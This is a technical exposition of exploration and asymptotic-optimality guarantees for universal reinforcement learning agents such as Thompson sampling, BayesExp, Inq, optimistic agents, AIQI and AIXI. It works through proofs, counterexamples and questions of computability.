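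The proof above extends to this version when horizons are bounded. The agent now draws at every step, so the problem in the middle of blocks disappears. For any β, there is a fixed n such that the next n steps carry all but a fraction β of the remaining weight. The agent follows a given survivor's optimal policy for n steps with probability at least about cⁿ, which replaces c² in the fourth step of the proof.

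The posterior and the predictions also converge with probability 1, not just in mean. The loss from the agent's next action, compared with acting optimally from now on, therefore goes to zero with probability 1. Up to an error of β, the value depends on only a fixed number of upcoming actions, so the gap in value also goes to zero. In the example with ν∞, the agent may still occasionally take α, but it will most likely go back after its next draw.

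If the horizon grows without limit, n grows too and cⁿ goes to zero, so the argument no longer works. Even with a bounded horizon, cⁿ can be as small as 10^(−22), as in the example of the 22-step path.

### Is the agent weakly optimal?

Cohen and colleagues call the Thompson sampling agent weakly optimal, but the 2016 paper they cite and Leike's thesis both leave that question open, and the 2017 account claims only optimality in mean. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* repeats the claim of weak optimality with the same citation, and explains informally that the agent tests clearly inferior policies less and less often. But testing them less often does not ensure weak optimality if each test lasts long enough.

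With the discount weights 1/(t(t+1)), the blocks last long enough to keep the average gap from converging to zero. For ε = 0.1, a block that starts at step t ends at about step 10t. If the agent is in A and draws a Bₖ whose change should already have happened, it plays "try" throughout the block, and the gap at step s is at least 0.6 × (1 − s/(10t)). Averaged over all steps up to the end of the block, the gap is at least 0.24. With probability 1 there are infinitely many such blocks, so the average gap does not converge to zero. The agent is still optimal in mean, because the chance of being in such a block at any given step goes to zero. After one of these blocks ends at step 1,000, it takes about 1,000 draws on average to get the next one, and each draw comes at a step number about ten times that of the draw before.

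For bounded horizons and a fixed ε, the claim by Cohen and colleagues is correct. The gap at the draws goes to zero with probability 1, and the expected gap within a block is at most 1/ε times the gap at its draw. The blocks are bounded in length, so the actual average gap follows the expected one by a version of the law of large numbers. With falling thresholds, the environments P and Q show that weak optimality can fail even under geometric discounting.

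Both counterexamples use small classes of environments, so they don't settle the question for the class of all computable environments. In that class, the agent might draw another environment that leads it to run the missing tests, such as pressing the button in P.

### What the agent does not learn

The Thompson agent tries a course of action only if that course is optimal in some environment the agent considers possible. BayesExp, by contrast, learns about every policy. According to the 2017 account, this is more than a reward-seeking agent needs, because the agent then has to understand even the parts of the environment it already knows to be low in reward.

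But a poor action can be the cheapest way to learn. Suppose that A and B have a third action, "look", which pays 0.5 in both and displays which environment the agent is in. With a weight of 0.1 on B, looking once and then acting on the answer is worth

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.626.

This is more than the 0.6 from playing "safe" forever, so AIXI looks at once. The Thompson agent never looks, because "try" is better in B and "safe" is better in A. It has to learn which environment it is in by trying, and in A it may lose a whole block of reward that way. Leike and colleagues report a similar 2017 finding by Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári. In certain slot-machine problems where one arm carries information about others, the most efficient way to explore uses arms that the agent already knows are inferior, and Thompson sampling rarely chooses them.

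The agent can look if its class of environments contains the mixture ξ itself. When it draws ξ, it follows the Bayes-optimal policy for a block, which in this example means looking. The class of all computable environments does not contain its own mixture, but a slightly larger class used for AIXI does. The weight of ξ never changes, because its predictions always match the agent's. Leike and colleagues point out that a designer can set this weight arbitrarily close to 1. At 0.99, the agent acts like AIXI in 99 per cent of its blocks on average and follows policies optimal for other environments in the rest. With an unfavourable prior, however, Thompson sampling can earn far less than AIXI's expected reward, as a later comparison on many-armed slot machines shows.

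## How does the agent of Cohen, Catt and Hutter reach strong optimality?

BayesExp and the Thompson agent are not strongly asymptotically optimal because they have to finish each long stretch of exploration they begin, and their value drops each time. Cohen and colleagues avoid this with the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, which decides at every step whether to explore. They proved in 2019 that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including stochastic ones, if its horizon is bounded.

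### The exploration rule

An m-step expedition is a plan that fixes an action for every way the next m steps could unfold. For each length m, Inq works out the expedition with the highest expected information gain, the same measure that BayesExp uses. Expeditions that Inq could have begun earlier also stay in play. If an m-step expedition began k steps ago, and k is less than m, it still prescribes an action for the present step. Inq takes this action with probability

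min{1/(m²(m+1)), η × expected information gain},

where the gain is the one calculated when the expedition began and η is a positive constant that the designer chooses. With the remaining probability, Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action, as AIXI would.

The first term in the brackets is a cap, which keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1:

| Length m | Cap for one expedition | Expeditions in play | Cap for this length |
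|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/12 | 2 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1/36 | 3 | 1/12 |
| 4 | 1/80 | 4 | 1/20 |
| 5 or more | at most 1/150 | 5 or more for each length | 1/5 in total |

There are m expeditions of length m to consider, so their total probability is at most m/(m²(m+1)) = 1/m − 1/(m+1). Summing this bound over all lengths gives 1, because all the other terms cancel.

The second term makes exploration depend on what the agent can still learn, not on the time step. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* points out that an agent which explores with probability 1/t may miss effects that occur at ever longer intervals. Suppose "try" gives a reward only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on. An agent that tries with probability 1/t has a 29 per cent chance of never trying at any of these steps. Inq's chance of trying at these steps does not shrink until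 it has learned what happens there.

### Why Inq never commits to an expedition

To complete an m-step expedition, Inq has to pick the prescribed action m times in a row, with a separate random draw each time. The rule gives the expedition the same probability ρ at every step, because ρ depends on the gain calculated at the start. Inq therefore completes the expedition with probability at least ρ^m.

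This is why Inq must also keep considering expeditions that began at earlier steps. If it followed only plans that begin at the present step, it might keep replacing one long plan with another and have no chance of finishing any of them. The proof could then not establish how accurate Inq's beliefs about the results of those plans are.

Inq's gap stays small because it draws separately at each step whether to explore. In environment A, "try" gives no reward and "safe" gives 0.6. When BayesExp has just committed to a long run of "try" there, its gap is close to 0.6. If Inq explores with probability 0.001 at every step, its gap is at most 0.0006.

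But long expeditions become extremely rare. For a path of 22 steps, the cap is 1/11,132, so the proof's lower bound on the probability that Inq walks it to the end from a given starting point is at most about 10^(−89). The actual probability can be higher, because new expeditions begin along the way and may prescribe the same actions. If the gain is large enough for all the caps to apply and every expedition that reaches the end of the path prescribes the right actions, the probability is about 10^(−35). In the earlier example of a path this long, the Thompson agent needs only about ten draws on average.

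### The two-environment example

As before, B has a prior weight of 0.1, and the agent can find out whether it is in A or B with a single "try". The expected information gain of this one-step expedition equals the entropy of the prior, 0.325 nats. With η = 1, Inq makes the expedition with probability 0.325, which is below the cap of 1/2.

Longer expeditions also gain at most 0.325 nats, but this is above their caps, so they get the full probabilities in the table. At step 1, with no earlier expedition under way, Inq explores with probability 0.47. This probability rises towards 0.825 for as long as Inq does not explore. Some exploratory steps may be "safe", because Inq learns just as much from a longer expedition if it plays "safe" first and "try" later. Still, Inq tries with probability at least 0.325 at every step, so it needs about three steps on average, and the chance that it has not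 tried after ten steps is less than 2 per cent. The 2011 agent and the Thompson agent take about 1,000 steps to get that far.

If Inq is in A, it continues exploring for a while after the first failed attempt. The longer expeditions from before that failure keep their probabilities, although there is nothing left to find out and they may prescribe any action. If they all prescribe "try" and the first failure comes at step 3, Inq makes 0.7 further attempts on average. Including the first failure, it loses about 1 unit of reward, compared with up to 6.6 for BayesExp and 13.8 for a Thompson agent that first draws B at step 125.

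With a weight of only 0.001 on B, the one-step expedition has a probability of 0.0079, and Inq makes its first attempt within about 126 steps on average, while BayesExp waits until about step 16,000. Like BayesExp, Inq explores without regard to danger. In the three-environment example, where the first "try" may trigger a trap, one attempt has an expected gain of 0.577 nats. This is above the cap for a one-step expedition, so Inq tries at the first step with a probability of at least 0.5.

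### The proof

The idea of the proof is that Inq must eventually learn the results of every informative plan. Otherwise it would forever keep a fixed chance of carrying one out and would gain an infinite amount of information, which is impossible.

1. **The true environment keeps its weight.** When μ generates the percepts, the expected value of 1/w(μ | h) never rises from one step to the next. A positive quantity with this property converges to a finite limit with probability 1, so w(μ | h) stays above some positive number. The chance that it ever falls below a tenth of the prior weight is at most 10 per cent.

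2. **Each expedition's probability goes to zero.** Let ρ be the probability that Inq gives to the m-step expedition that begins at step t. Since ρ is at most η times the gain,

   ρ^(m+1) ≤ η × ρ^m × gain.

   Inq completes the expedition with probability at least ρ^m, so ρ^m × gain is no larger than the information that Inq expects to gain over the next m steps from its actual behaviour. Now take every m-th step, so that these periods do not overlap. Over all of them, the expected information gain under the mixture is at most the entropy of the prior, Ent(w). There are m such series of steps, and expectations in μ are at most 1/w(μ) times those under the mixture. The expected sum of ρ^(m+1) over all steps t is therefore at most

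   m × η × Ent(w)/w(μ).

   A sum of positive terms can be finite only if the terms go to zero, so ρ does too, with probability 1.

3. **The total exploration probability goes to zero.** All expeditions of at least M steps together have a probability of at most 1/M. To get the total below 0.01, set M = 200. The long expeditions then contribute at most 0.005, and the others are a finite number of terms that all go to zero.

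4. **Predictions become accurate for every plan of a fixed length.** For a given m the cap never changes, so ρ can go to zero only if the highest possible gain does. As in the proof for BayesExp, the KL divergence between μ and the mixture is at most this gain divided by w(μ | h), whichever plan the agent might follow. If μ has a posterior weight of 0.1 and the gain is below 0.00002 nats, the two differ by at most 0.01 in the probability of any event within the next m steps.

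5. **The value converges.** Choose m so that rewards after the next m steps can change a value by at most ε. First compare the best policy for μ with the Bayes-optimal policy. Ignoring the later rewards costs at most ε for each policy, and so do the errors in predicting its results, once the predictions are good enough. The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore within 4ε of the optimum in μ. Inq follows it for m steps in a row with probability at least (1 − β)^m if its exploration probability stays below β, so Inq's gap is at most

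   4ε + 1/(1 − β)^m − 1.

   With a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, m is 44, and for β = 0.0001 the gap is at most 0.044.

The last step needs a small correction. Cohen and colleagues assume that β eventually bounds the exploration probability on every possible continuation of the history, but the third step shows this only along the history that actually occurs. An unlikely percept might reveal many new things to explore and raise the probability above β. But it is enough that the expected exploration probability at each of the next m steps goes to zero, which happens with probability 1.

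Catt's doctoral thesis, *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2022), traces Inq's algorithm and a few of the lemmas in this argument to an earlier agent of Cohen's, the extremely short-sighted "Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence".

### What the bound limits

The second step bounds the sum of ρ^(m+1), not the sum of ρ. In the two-environment example with m = 1, the bound is 0.325/0.1 = 3.25 if the agent is in B and 0.36 if it is in A. The actual sum is at most 0.325 in both cases.

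The expected number of steps at which ρ exceeds a given level x is at most the bound divided by x^(m+1). For x = 0.01, this allows 32,500 steps for one-step expeditions in B and 975 million steps for three-step expeditions. The prior weight of the true environment μ matters even more in a large class. If the shortest program for μ has 100 bits, 1/w(μ) can be about 10^30 or more. The theorem therefore gives no useful estimate of how long Inq takes to learn.

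If the sum of all exploration probabilities were always finite, the theorem would be false, because Inq would stop exploring at some point with probability 1 and miss any later change. The environments Bₖ, in which "try" starts to give a reward of 1 at step k, illustrate how Inq keeps exploring. As before, A has a prior weight of 1/2 and each Bₖ has 1/(2k(k+1)). In this class, the most informative expedition of any length consists of playing "try" at every step. Once Inq has departed from an expedition, the rest of that plan no longer affects the calculated gain and can prescribe anything. We assume that it still prescribes "try".

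Inq's exploration probability in A then falls roughly like 1/√t, from about 3 per cent at step 10,000 to 0.4 per cent at step one million. Inq makes roughly 7,000 failed attempts in the first million steps. For expeditions of any single length m, the probabilities fall fast enough to have a finite sum, but exploration never ends because Inq moves on to ever longer expeditions.

If "try" starts to give reward at step 20,000, Inq detects the change within about 40 steps on average, whereas BayesExp with thresholds of 1/√t could take more than 2.7 million steps to do so. Inq's gap in A still goes to zero and is about 0.002 at step one million.

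### What the other assumptions do

The true environment has to be in the class because the first two steps both rely on its positive prior weight. Cohen and colleagues consider this a very mild assumption when the class contains all computable environments.

The second step also needs a prior with finite entropy. Because AIXI's prior has infinite entropy, Inq uses weights proportional to 2^(−K(ν)(1+ε)) for some ε > 0, where K(ν) is again the length of the shortest program for ν. With ε = 0.1, ten extra bits of program length divide the weight by 2,048, compared with 1,024 in AIXI's prior.

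Cohen and colleagues remark that their results hold for any prior that gives every environment in the class positive weight, which seems to omit the entropy condition. The remark is correct if the set of possible percepts is finite. In that case, the Blackwell-Dubins theorem used in the proof for Thompson sampling implies that the information Inq expects to gain over any fixed number of steps goes to zero, even if the prior has infinite entropy. This makes ρ go to zero but gives no numerical bound.

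Inq needs a stochastic policy because Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal in this class under a computable discount function. The last step of the proof uses this randomness, since exploration reduces the value only in proportion to the probability of exploring.

### Does the result hold for longer horizons?

Because the horizon is bounded, the proof can use the same number m at every time step. Cohen and colleagues suspect that Inq would not be strongly optimal without a bounded horizon, and Catt repeats this suspicion. The fourth step of the proof shows that, for each fixed m, predictions for the next m time steps become accurate, but it does not establish how soon. Under the weights 1/(t(t+1)), an agent at time t needs accurate predictions for about the next 9t steps to get within 0.1 of the right value, and that number may grow faster than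 the agent can learn. Cohen and colleagues leave open whether Inq is strongly optimal with an unbounded horizon, whether a modified version could be, and whether strong optimality is then impossible for any agent.

The suspicion about Inq is correct for the weights 1/(t(t+1)), and a variation on A and Bₖ shows why. In environment A′, "safe" gives a reward of 0.6, but a "try" at step s starts a detour that gives no reward and lasts until step 2s, whatever the agent does. Environment B′ₖ is the same up to step k. After step k, every "try" outside a detour gives a reward of 1 and starts no new detour. A′ and B′ₖ have the same prior weights as A and Bₖ, and η = 1.

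Suppose Inq is in A′ and tries at step 1,000. When the detour ends at step 2,000, the environments that would have changed in the meantime have a combined weight of about 1/2,000, so another "try" has an expected gain of about 0.0043 nats. Inq therefore tries again within about 230 steps on average and gets no reward until after step 4,000. In general, it waits at most about t/ln t steps before it starts a detour of more than t steps. The share of time it spends collecting rewards goes to zero, and so does its value. The best policy is worth 0.6 outside detours and never less than 0.3 within them. The gap between the best policy's value and Inq's therefore stays at about 0.3 or more in the long run, so Inq fails all three guarantees.

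In this example, the horizon grows too fast for Inq's exploration rule, though not for its predictions. Inq's chance of exploring at any one step goes to zero, but its chance of exploring at least once within the horizon goes to 1, and one exploratory action is enough to lose half of the optimal value. A more cautious randomised agent is strongly optimal in the same class. From step 3 on, when it is not on a detour, it tries with probability 1/(t ln t) until it receives a reward of 1, and then it tries forever. These probabilities sum to infinity, so the agent eventually notices any change, but the chance of a detour within the effective horizon goes to zero.

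Inq also fails in A′ when its class contains all computable environments. A power of two always falls between the start and the end of a detour. The environment B′ₖ that changes at that step has a short program, because the program only has to encode the exponent, so the weight of B′ₖ shrinks far more slowly than 1/t. Inq soon has little left to learn from "safe", so "try" is almost always the more informative action outside detours, and Inq again takes it long before a horizon has passed.

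The example answers the first of the three questions for horizons that grow in proportion to t, but not for those that grow more slowly. It does not show that a modified Inq must fail, or that strong optimality is impossible for every agent with an unbounded horizon. The more recent work on strong guarantees does not go beyond bounded horizons either. *A Model-Free Universal AI* extends its relaxed guarantee beyond geometric discounting, but only to discount functions that fall even faster.

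## What do optimism and a fixed rate of random exploration achieve?

Inq has to calculate how much it could learn from every possible plan, but some agents explore by much simpler rules. An optimistic agent acts as if it were in the best environment that it cannot yet rule out. This works in finite classes of environments but not in the class of all computable environments. Taking random actions at a constant rate also works in the larger class, but it causes a small permanent loss.

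### Optimism in deterministic environments

Sunehag and Hutter introduced their optimistic agent in 2012 for finite classes of deterministic environments and geometric discounting. It has no prior and repeats three steps:

1. Among the environments that fit the history, choose one with the highest optimal value.
2. Follow that environment's optimal policy until a percept contradicts the environment.
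3. Remove every environment that the percept contradicts, and choose again.

In the two-environment example, the optimal value is 1 in B and 0.6 in A, so the agent tries at the first step. If it is in B, it receives 1 and carries on. If it is in A, the missing reward rules out B, and the agent plays "safe" from step 2 on. It loses 0.6 units of reward, compared with about 1 unit for Inq. B also has the highest value in the three-environment example, so the agent again tries at the first step, however likely the trap is.

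From some step on, the agent is exactly optimal. Each contradiction removes at least one environment, so only finitely many contradictions can occur, and the agent eventually settles on an environment ν that is never contradicted. It then receives exactly the rewards that ν predicts. The true environment μ is never contradicted either, and the agent preferred ν to it, so these rewards are worth at least as much as those the best policy would earn in μ. AIXI's estimate of its own value also becomes accurate, but unlike an optimist's estimate, it may be lower than the optimal value.

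The same reasoning limits the number of mistakes. If the agent's chosen environment survives the next effective horizon, the agent's gap is at most ε, so larger gaps occur only shortly before a contradiction. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, show that the gap exceeds ε on at most

K × ln(1/ε)/(1 − g)

steps, where g is the discount factor and K is the number of contradictions. K is at most one less than the number of environments. For A and B with g = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 29 steps. The agent actually has such a gap at one step if it is in A, and never if it is in B.

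K can be far smaller than the number of environments if the environments share "laws", rules that each predict part of the next percept. Suppose there are 20 actions, and each always gives the same reward, either 0 or 1. There are then about a million environments but only 40 laws, two for each action. Every contradiction removes a law, and 20 laws must remain to describe an environment, so K is at most 20. With the same g and ε, the limit is about 600 steps instead of 31 million.

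### What an optimist tests

Sunehag and Hutter call it irrational to explore purely for information, as BayesExp does. If one option is worth between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, an agent has no reason to test the first. But an optimist would choose an option worth between 0.2 and 0.85 over both, because it might be the best.

If all values in each range are equally likely, this choice violates the usual axioms of rational betting, because the average of the third range is only 0.525. Sunehag and Hutter therefore weaken the axioms. A classical agent uses one probability distribution and accepts a bet if its expected profit is positive. An optimist uses a set of distributions and accepts the bet if the expected profit is positive under any of them, so it may accept both sides of the same bet. They defend this because an agent often has to accept a bet to learn how it would have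 turned out.

An optimistic agent can also miss information that it could get at little loss of reward. Like the Thompson agent, it would never use the action "look", which reveals the environment and gives a reward of 0.5, because trying could give a higher reward.

### Stochastic environments

The history may never contradict a stochastic environment outright, so the agent needs another rule for excluding environments. It permanently excludes an environment once the probability that environment assigns to the history falls below a fraction z of the highest. It also chooses its favourite environment again at every step, because an environment can stop being the favourite without being contradicted.

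Suppose that one environment gives a reward with probability 0.8 at each step and another with probability 0.5. With z = 0.01, the agent excludes the second environment if the first ten steps all give a reward. This may be a mistake, because the second environment also produces ten rewards in the first ten steps with probability 1/1,024. The probability that the agent ever excludes the true environment is at most z times the number of other environments, which is 1 per cent here.

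If the agent never excludes the true environment, the gap goes to zero. Every other environment either becomes so improbable that the agent excludes it, or comes to make the same predictions as the true one about the agent's own behaviour. The guarantee is weaker than strong asymptotic optimality because the agent may exclude the true environment. A smaller z makes this less likely, but the agent then takes longer to exclude false environments.

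Sunehag and Hutter avoid exclusions altogether in a version that chooses among several Bayesian mixtures, each of which gives the true environment positive weight. The agent is strongly optimal if, from some step on, the optimal value in at least one mixture is no lower than in the true environment. Suppose two priors give B weights of 0.1 and 0.2. The first makes "safe" look better, but under the second, trying is worth 0.632, so the agent tries. Sunehag and Hutter suggest building the mixtures from several natural-looking universal Turing machines. A single dogmatic prior then could not keep the agent on a poor policy if another mixture gave a higher value to a different policy.

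### Compact classes

Optimism also works in some infinite classes, such as compact ones. Roughly, a class is compact if, for every ε > 0, finitely many of its environments approximate all the others, with an error of at most ε in the value of any policy after any history. The agent can then use only those finitely many environments and become optimal to within a chosen tolerance. To eliminate the remaining error in the limit, the 2012 version keeps all environments within a certain distance of the plausible ones and shrinks that distance to zero.

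Sunehag and Hutter give the MDPs with a fixed number of states as an example of a compact class, but whether this class is compact depends on how one measures distance. Their 2012 paper uses total variation distance over the entire infinite future. Two coins that land heads with probabilities 0.50 and 0.51 are then as far apart as possible, because one can tell them apart with certainty from their long-run frequencies, so the class is not compact. The 2015 paper solves this problem by comparing values instead, since under discounting a slight difference in probabilities changes the values only slightly.

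### Why optimism fails in the class of all computable environments

The class containing A and every environment Bₖ, in which "try" pays 0 before step k and 1 from then on, is not compact. In A, the optimistic agent tries at step 1 because B₁ would pay 1. The attempt fails and rules out B₁, but B₂ would pay 1 at step 2, so the agent tries again, and so on. It never stops exploring, so it never receives any reward and its gap stays at 0.6, whereas AIXI can fail by exploring too little.

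In the class of all computable environments, optimism does not determine what the agent does. After any history and for any action, some environment fits the history and gives the maximum reward of 1 at every later step if the agent keeps taking that action. An optimistic agent therefore rates all actions equally, and its behaviour depends on how it breaks ties. A better deterministic tie-breaking rule could not make the agent strongly optimal, because Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is.

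The agent can do better if it starts with a few environments and adds the others slowly. Sunehag and Hutter prove that this version is weakly optimal in every countable class of deterministic environments if the number of environments added by step t grows more slowly than t. They state the theorem for an agent that maximizes only its next reward. With other discount factors, each addition can cause errors for up to about two effective horizons, but the agent is still weakly optimal.

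Suppose that the true environment is A, and that the agent starts by considering only A and adds Bₙ at step n². Its first five tries are at steps 1, 4, 25, 676 and 458,329. The gaps grow because each failure also rules out many environments that the agent has not yet added. If the reward for "try" appeared at step 20,000, the agent would discover it at step 458,329. If it appeared at step 500,000, the agent would not discover it until about step 210 billion.

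The proof does not carry over to stochastic environments. A new environment's predictions may differ from the others' for a very long time before there is enough evidence to decide between them, and Sunehag and Hutter have no bound on that time. They therefore cannot choose a rate of adding environments that makes the average error go to zero.

### How AIQI works

Random exploration does not depend on which environments the agent considers possible. *A Model-Free Universal AI* combines it with an agent called AIQI, short for "Universal AI with Q-Induction". AIQI predicts the return of each action without a model of its environment. The return is the discounted reward over the next H steps if AIQI takes that action now and then behaves as usual. AIQI picks an action uniformly at random with a fixed probability τ, and otherwise takes the action with the highest expected return.

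AIQI predicts with Bayesian mixtures, as AIXI does, but its hypotheses are about returns instead of percepts. It rounds each return down to one of M levels. AIQI learns each return only after H steps, so it uses N separate predictors, each responsible for every N-th step. When a predictor's turn comes, AIQI already knows all the earlier returns in that predictor's record.

A policy is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal if, in every environment of the class and with probability 1, the gap eventually stays below any number greater than ε. AIQI meets this guarantee under geometric discounting with factor g if five conditions hold:

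- The exploration rate τ is positive and at most ε(1 − g)/10.
- The number of levels M is at least 10/(ε(1 − g)).
- The return horizon H is the smallest number of steps after which at most a chosen fraction η of the discount weight is left, where η is at most ε(1 − g)/10.
- The number of predictors N is at least H + ln(ε/5)/ln g.
- In every environment of the class, each predictor gives positive weight to the true distribution of returns (the grain of truth).

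The last condition is circular, because the true returns depend on AIQI's own policy, which depends on its predictors. The table gives the largest permitted τ and the smallest permitted values of the other settings.

| g | ε | τ | M | H | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 66 | 104 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 88 | 147 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 917 | 1,307 |

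### The proof for AIQI

1. **Predictions become accurate for AIQI's own behaviour.** The predictors give the truth positive weight, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies, as it does in the proof for Thompson sampling.
2. **They become accurate for every short plan.** AIQI carries out any plan of n steps with probability at least (τ/number of actions)ⁿ. A prediction error that appears only under that plan therefore shows up in AIQI's own behaviour, reduced by at most this factor. The factor is fixed, so if the error in AIQI's own behaviour goes to zero, so does the error for the plan.
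3. **Each single choice becomes nearly optimal.** Compare AIQI's next action with the best one, assuming that it behaves as usual afterwards. In the limit, the loss is at most 2/M + 2η + 2τ, from rounding, ignored later rewards and random actions.
4. **The small losses limit the whole gap.** The gap at one step is at most the loss from the next choice plus g times the expected gap one step later, along a suitable plan. Repeating this for L = N − H + 1 steps gives a limit of

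   g^L + (2/M + 2η + 2τ)/(1 − g).

Under the theorem's conditions, each of the four terms is at most ε/5. The remaining ε/5 covers AIQI's prediction errors, which persist at every finite step.

This proof gives very little information about learning speed. With two actions and the settings in the first row of the table, it requires an error of at most about 10^(−129) in the predictions for AIQI's own behaviour.

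### Random exploration for AIXI

The second step of the proof also works for an ordinary Bayesian agent. If AIXI takes a uniformly random action with probability τ at every step and otherwise follows its usual rule, its mixture becomes accurate for every plan of any fixed length. Under geometric discounting, the Bayes-optimal policy then becomes nearly optimal in the true environment. The probability that the agent first departs from this policy k steps from now is at most τ, and the departure loses at most g^k in value. Summing over all k bounds the expected loss from exploration by τ/(1 − g), which is 0.01 for τ = 0.001 and g = 0.9. The class has to contain the true environment, but the agent needs no grain of truth about its own returns.

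*A Model-Free Universal AI* applies the method to Self-AIXI, a 2023 agent that learns a model of its own policy as well as of its environment. Constant random exploration replaces assumptions in the original proof that the paper calls unjustified.

AIQI depends more than AIXI on its own exploration. Suppose that an episode pays 1 if the agent takes action 1 at every step, 0 if it starts with action 1 and later departs from it, and 0.2 if it starts with any other action. Suppose also that another agent generates the history and completes the sequence in only 10 per cent of the episodes that it starts with action 1. AIQI learns that starting with action 1 pays 0.1 on average, so it prefers to start with a different action, which pays 0.2. An agent with an accurate model of the environment would predict that it could complete the sequence and receive 1.

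### The permanent loss

In A, AIQI randomly chooses "try" with probability τ/2 at every step, even after it has learned that "try" gives no reward. Its gap therefore settles at 0.3τ. For τ = 0.001, this is only 0.0003, far below the permitted 0.1, but over a million steps it adds up to about 300 units of reward. Since the gap never goes to zero, AIQI narrowly fails all three of the original guarantees in a class of two environments.

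The designer of AIQI has to fix the tolerance ε in advance, so no single version reaches every tolerance. A smaller ε requires a smaller τ, which slows exploration. With τ = 0.001 and two actions, an agent that otherwise prefers "safe" first tries the other action after 2,000 steps on average. Its probability of completing a particular path of 22 unattractive steps from a given start is about 10^(−73). *Exploration Potential* (2016) calls such random exploration a poor strategy, although the best deep-learning agents of the time relied on it.

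Letting the exploration rate τ fall to zero would remove the permanent loss, but the proof would no longer work, because random actions would test each plan less often and the prediction errors might not shrink fast enough to compensate.

An agent that explores at a constant rate also keeps taking actions that it correctly predicts are bad. Suppose the action "safe" gives a reward of 0.6 and taking "try" once permanently ends all reward. Even if AIQI predicts this correctly, with τ = 0.001 it will take "try" after 2,000 steps on average. Its gap is about 0.003 before it does so and 0 afterwards, so it satisfies the guarantee throughout.

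*A Model-Free Universal AI* tests a computable version of AIQI that starts with almost entirely random actions and gradually lowers its exploration rate to a minimum of 1 per cent. With that minimum and a discount factor of 0.9, the theorem would require ε to be at least 1, and every policy meets that guarantee.

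## Can these agents be computed, and do the guarantees hold among other learners?

An agent that meets any of the three guarantees in all computable environments must be uncomputable, because a computable environment can predict a computable agent and reward whatever it is unlikely to do. A program can still approximate some uncomputable agents, although nobody can tell how close the approximation is. Because these agents are uncomputable, a world that contains two of them is generally not a computable environment for either, so the theorems do not cover it.

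### Limit computability

A function is limit computable if a program can produce an endless series of answers that converges to the right one, even if there is no way to tell when an answer is close. For example, to find out whether a program halts, one can run it, answer "no" while it is running, and change the answer to "yes" if it stops. The answer changes at most once and is eventually right, but a "no" may never be certain. Leike calls such a procedure an anytime algorithm, because one can interrupt it at any time and take the latest answer. He requires any ideal of a perfect agent to be limit computable, since an ordinary computer cannot approximate one that isn't.

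AIXI's predictions are limit computable. No program can list exactly those programs that compute an environment, because it would have to decide which ones never get stuck. AIXI's mixture therefore includes programs that may get stuck. An algorithm can approximate the probability of a history by running all programs in parallel and adding their contributions as they arrive, so the estimate never falls. The probability of the next percept is a ratio of two such probabilities, so its estimate may rise and fall as it converges.

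Choosing an action is harder because of ties. If two actions have the same value, their estimated values converge to the same number, but which estimate is higher may keep changing forever. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) states that AIXI is not limit computable. Leike's thesis proves narrower results. His proof that an optimal policy can fail to be limit computable uses a specially constructed environment and a fixed rule for breaking ties. He proves that AIXI itself is not computable, whichever universal Turing machine defines its prior.

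The proof of that result is by contradiction. If AIXI were computable, the class would contain an environment μ that gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and reward 1 forever after the agent first does something else. As in Orseau's proof, AIXI would learn what reward its own policy gets, so it would eventually depart from that policy, which is a contradiction.

Ties matter less if the agent accepts a small loss. It can keep its current choice until another action looks better by some margin, so its choice changes only finitely many times. With a margin of ε/2^t at step t, the total loss is at most ε. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) applies a similar approximation to BayesExp, using nearly optimal policies for both reward and information. The resulting agent is weakly optimal in all computable stochastic environments if a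 program can compute suitable thresholds.

| Agent | Exact version | Approximate version |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy for one known computable environment | limit computable | computable |
| AIXI | not computable | limit computable |
| BayesExp | not computable, and Leike expects it not to be limit computable | limit computable and still weakly optimal |

One cannot simply run a limit-computable agent, because a real agent has to act after a finite amount of computation. If a program sets how long to compute before each action, the agent and this stopping rule together form a computable policy, which fails in some computable environment.

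### Smaller classes

The approximate agents become computable if one program can compute every environment in the class from its number on a list, and the prior weights are computable and sum to 1. The mixture is then a computable environment, so the first row of the table applies to it. The class containing A and every Bₖ meets these conditions, as does the class of finite-state MDPs with rational probabilities and rewards, even if part of the state is hidden. A program can also draw from the posterior for Thompson sampling and calculate information gain over a fixed number of steps for BayesExp and Inq. But any such list omits some computable environments, including those that defeat the agent.

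An agent can be computable but still slow. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, the agent has to plan 22 steps ahead. If there are two actions and two percepts, there are 4^22, or about 18 trillion, possible futures to consider. Leike notes that in MDPs with hidden states, even deciding whether some policy exceeds a given value is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

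### The grain-of-truth problem

The proofs all assume that the true environment is in the class, but this can fail when the environment contains another learner. If two Thompson sampling agents play a game, each is part of the other's environment. Since the agents are uncomputable, their environments generally are too. Enlarging the class does not obviously help, because the Bayes-optimal agent for a larger class is usually harder to compute. According to Leike, a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

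Game theorists met this difficulty earlier. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players of an infinitely repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own policy. Their theorem requires each player's prior to contain what they called a grain of truth, meaning that it gives some weight to the policies the other players actually follow. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the Bayes-optimal policies for priors over that class.

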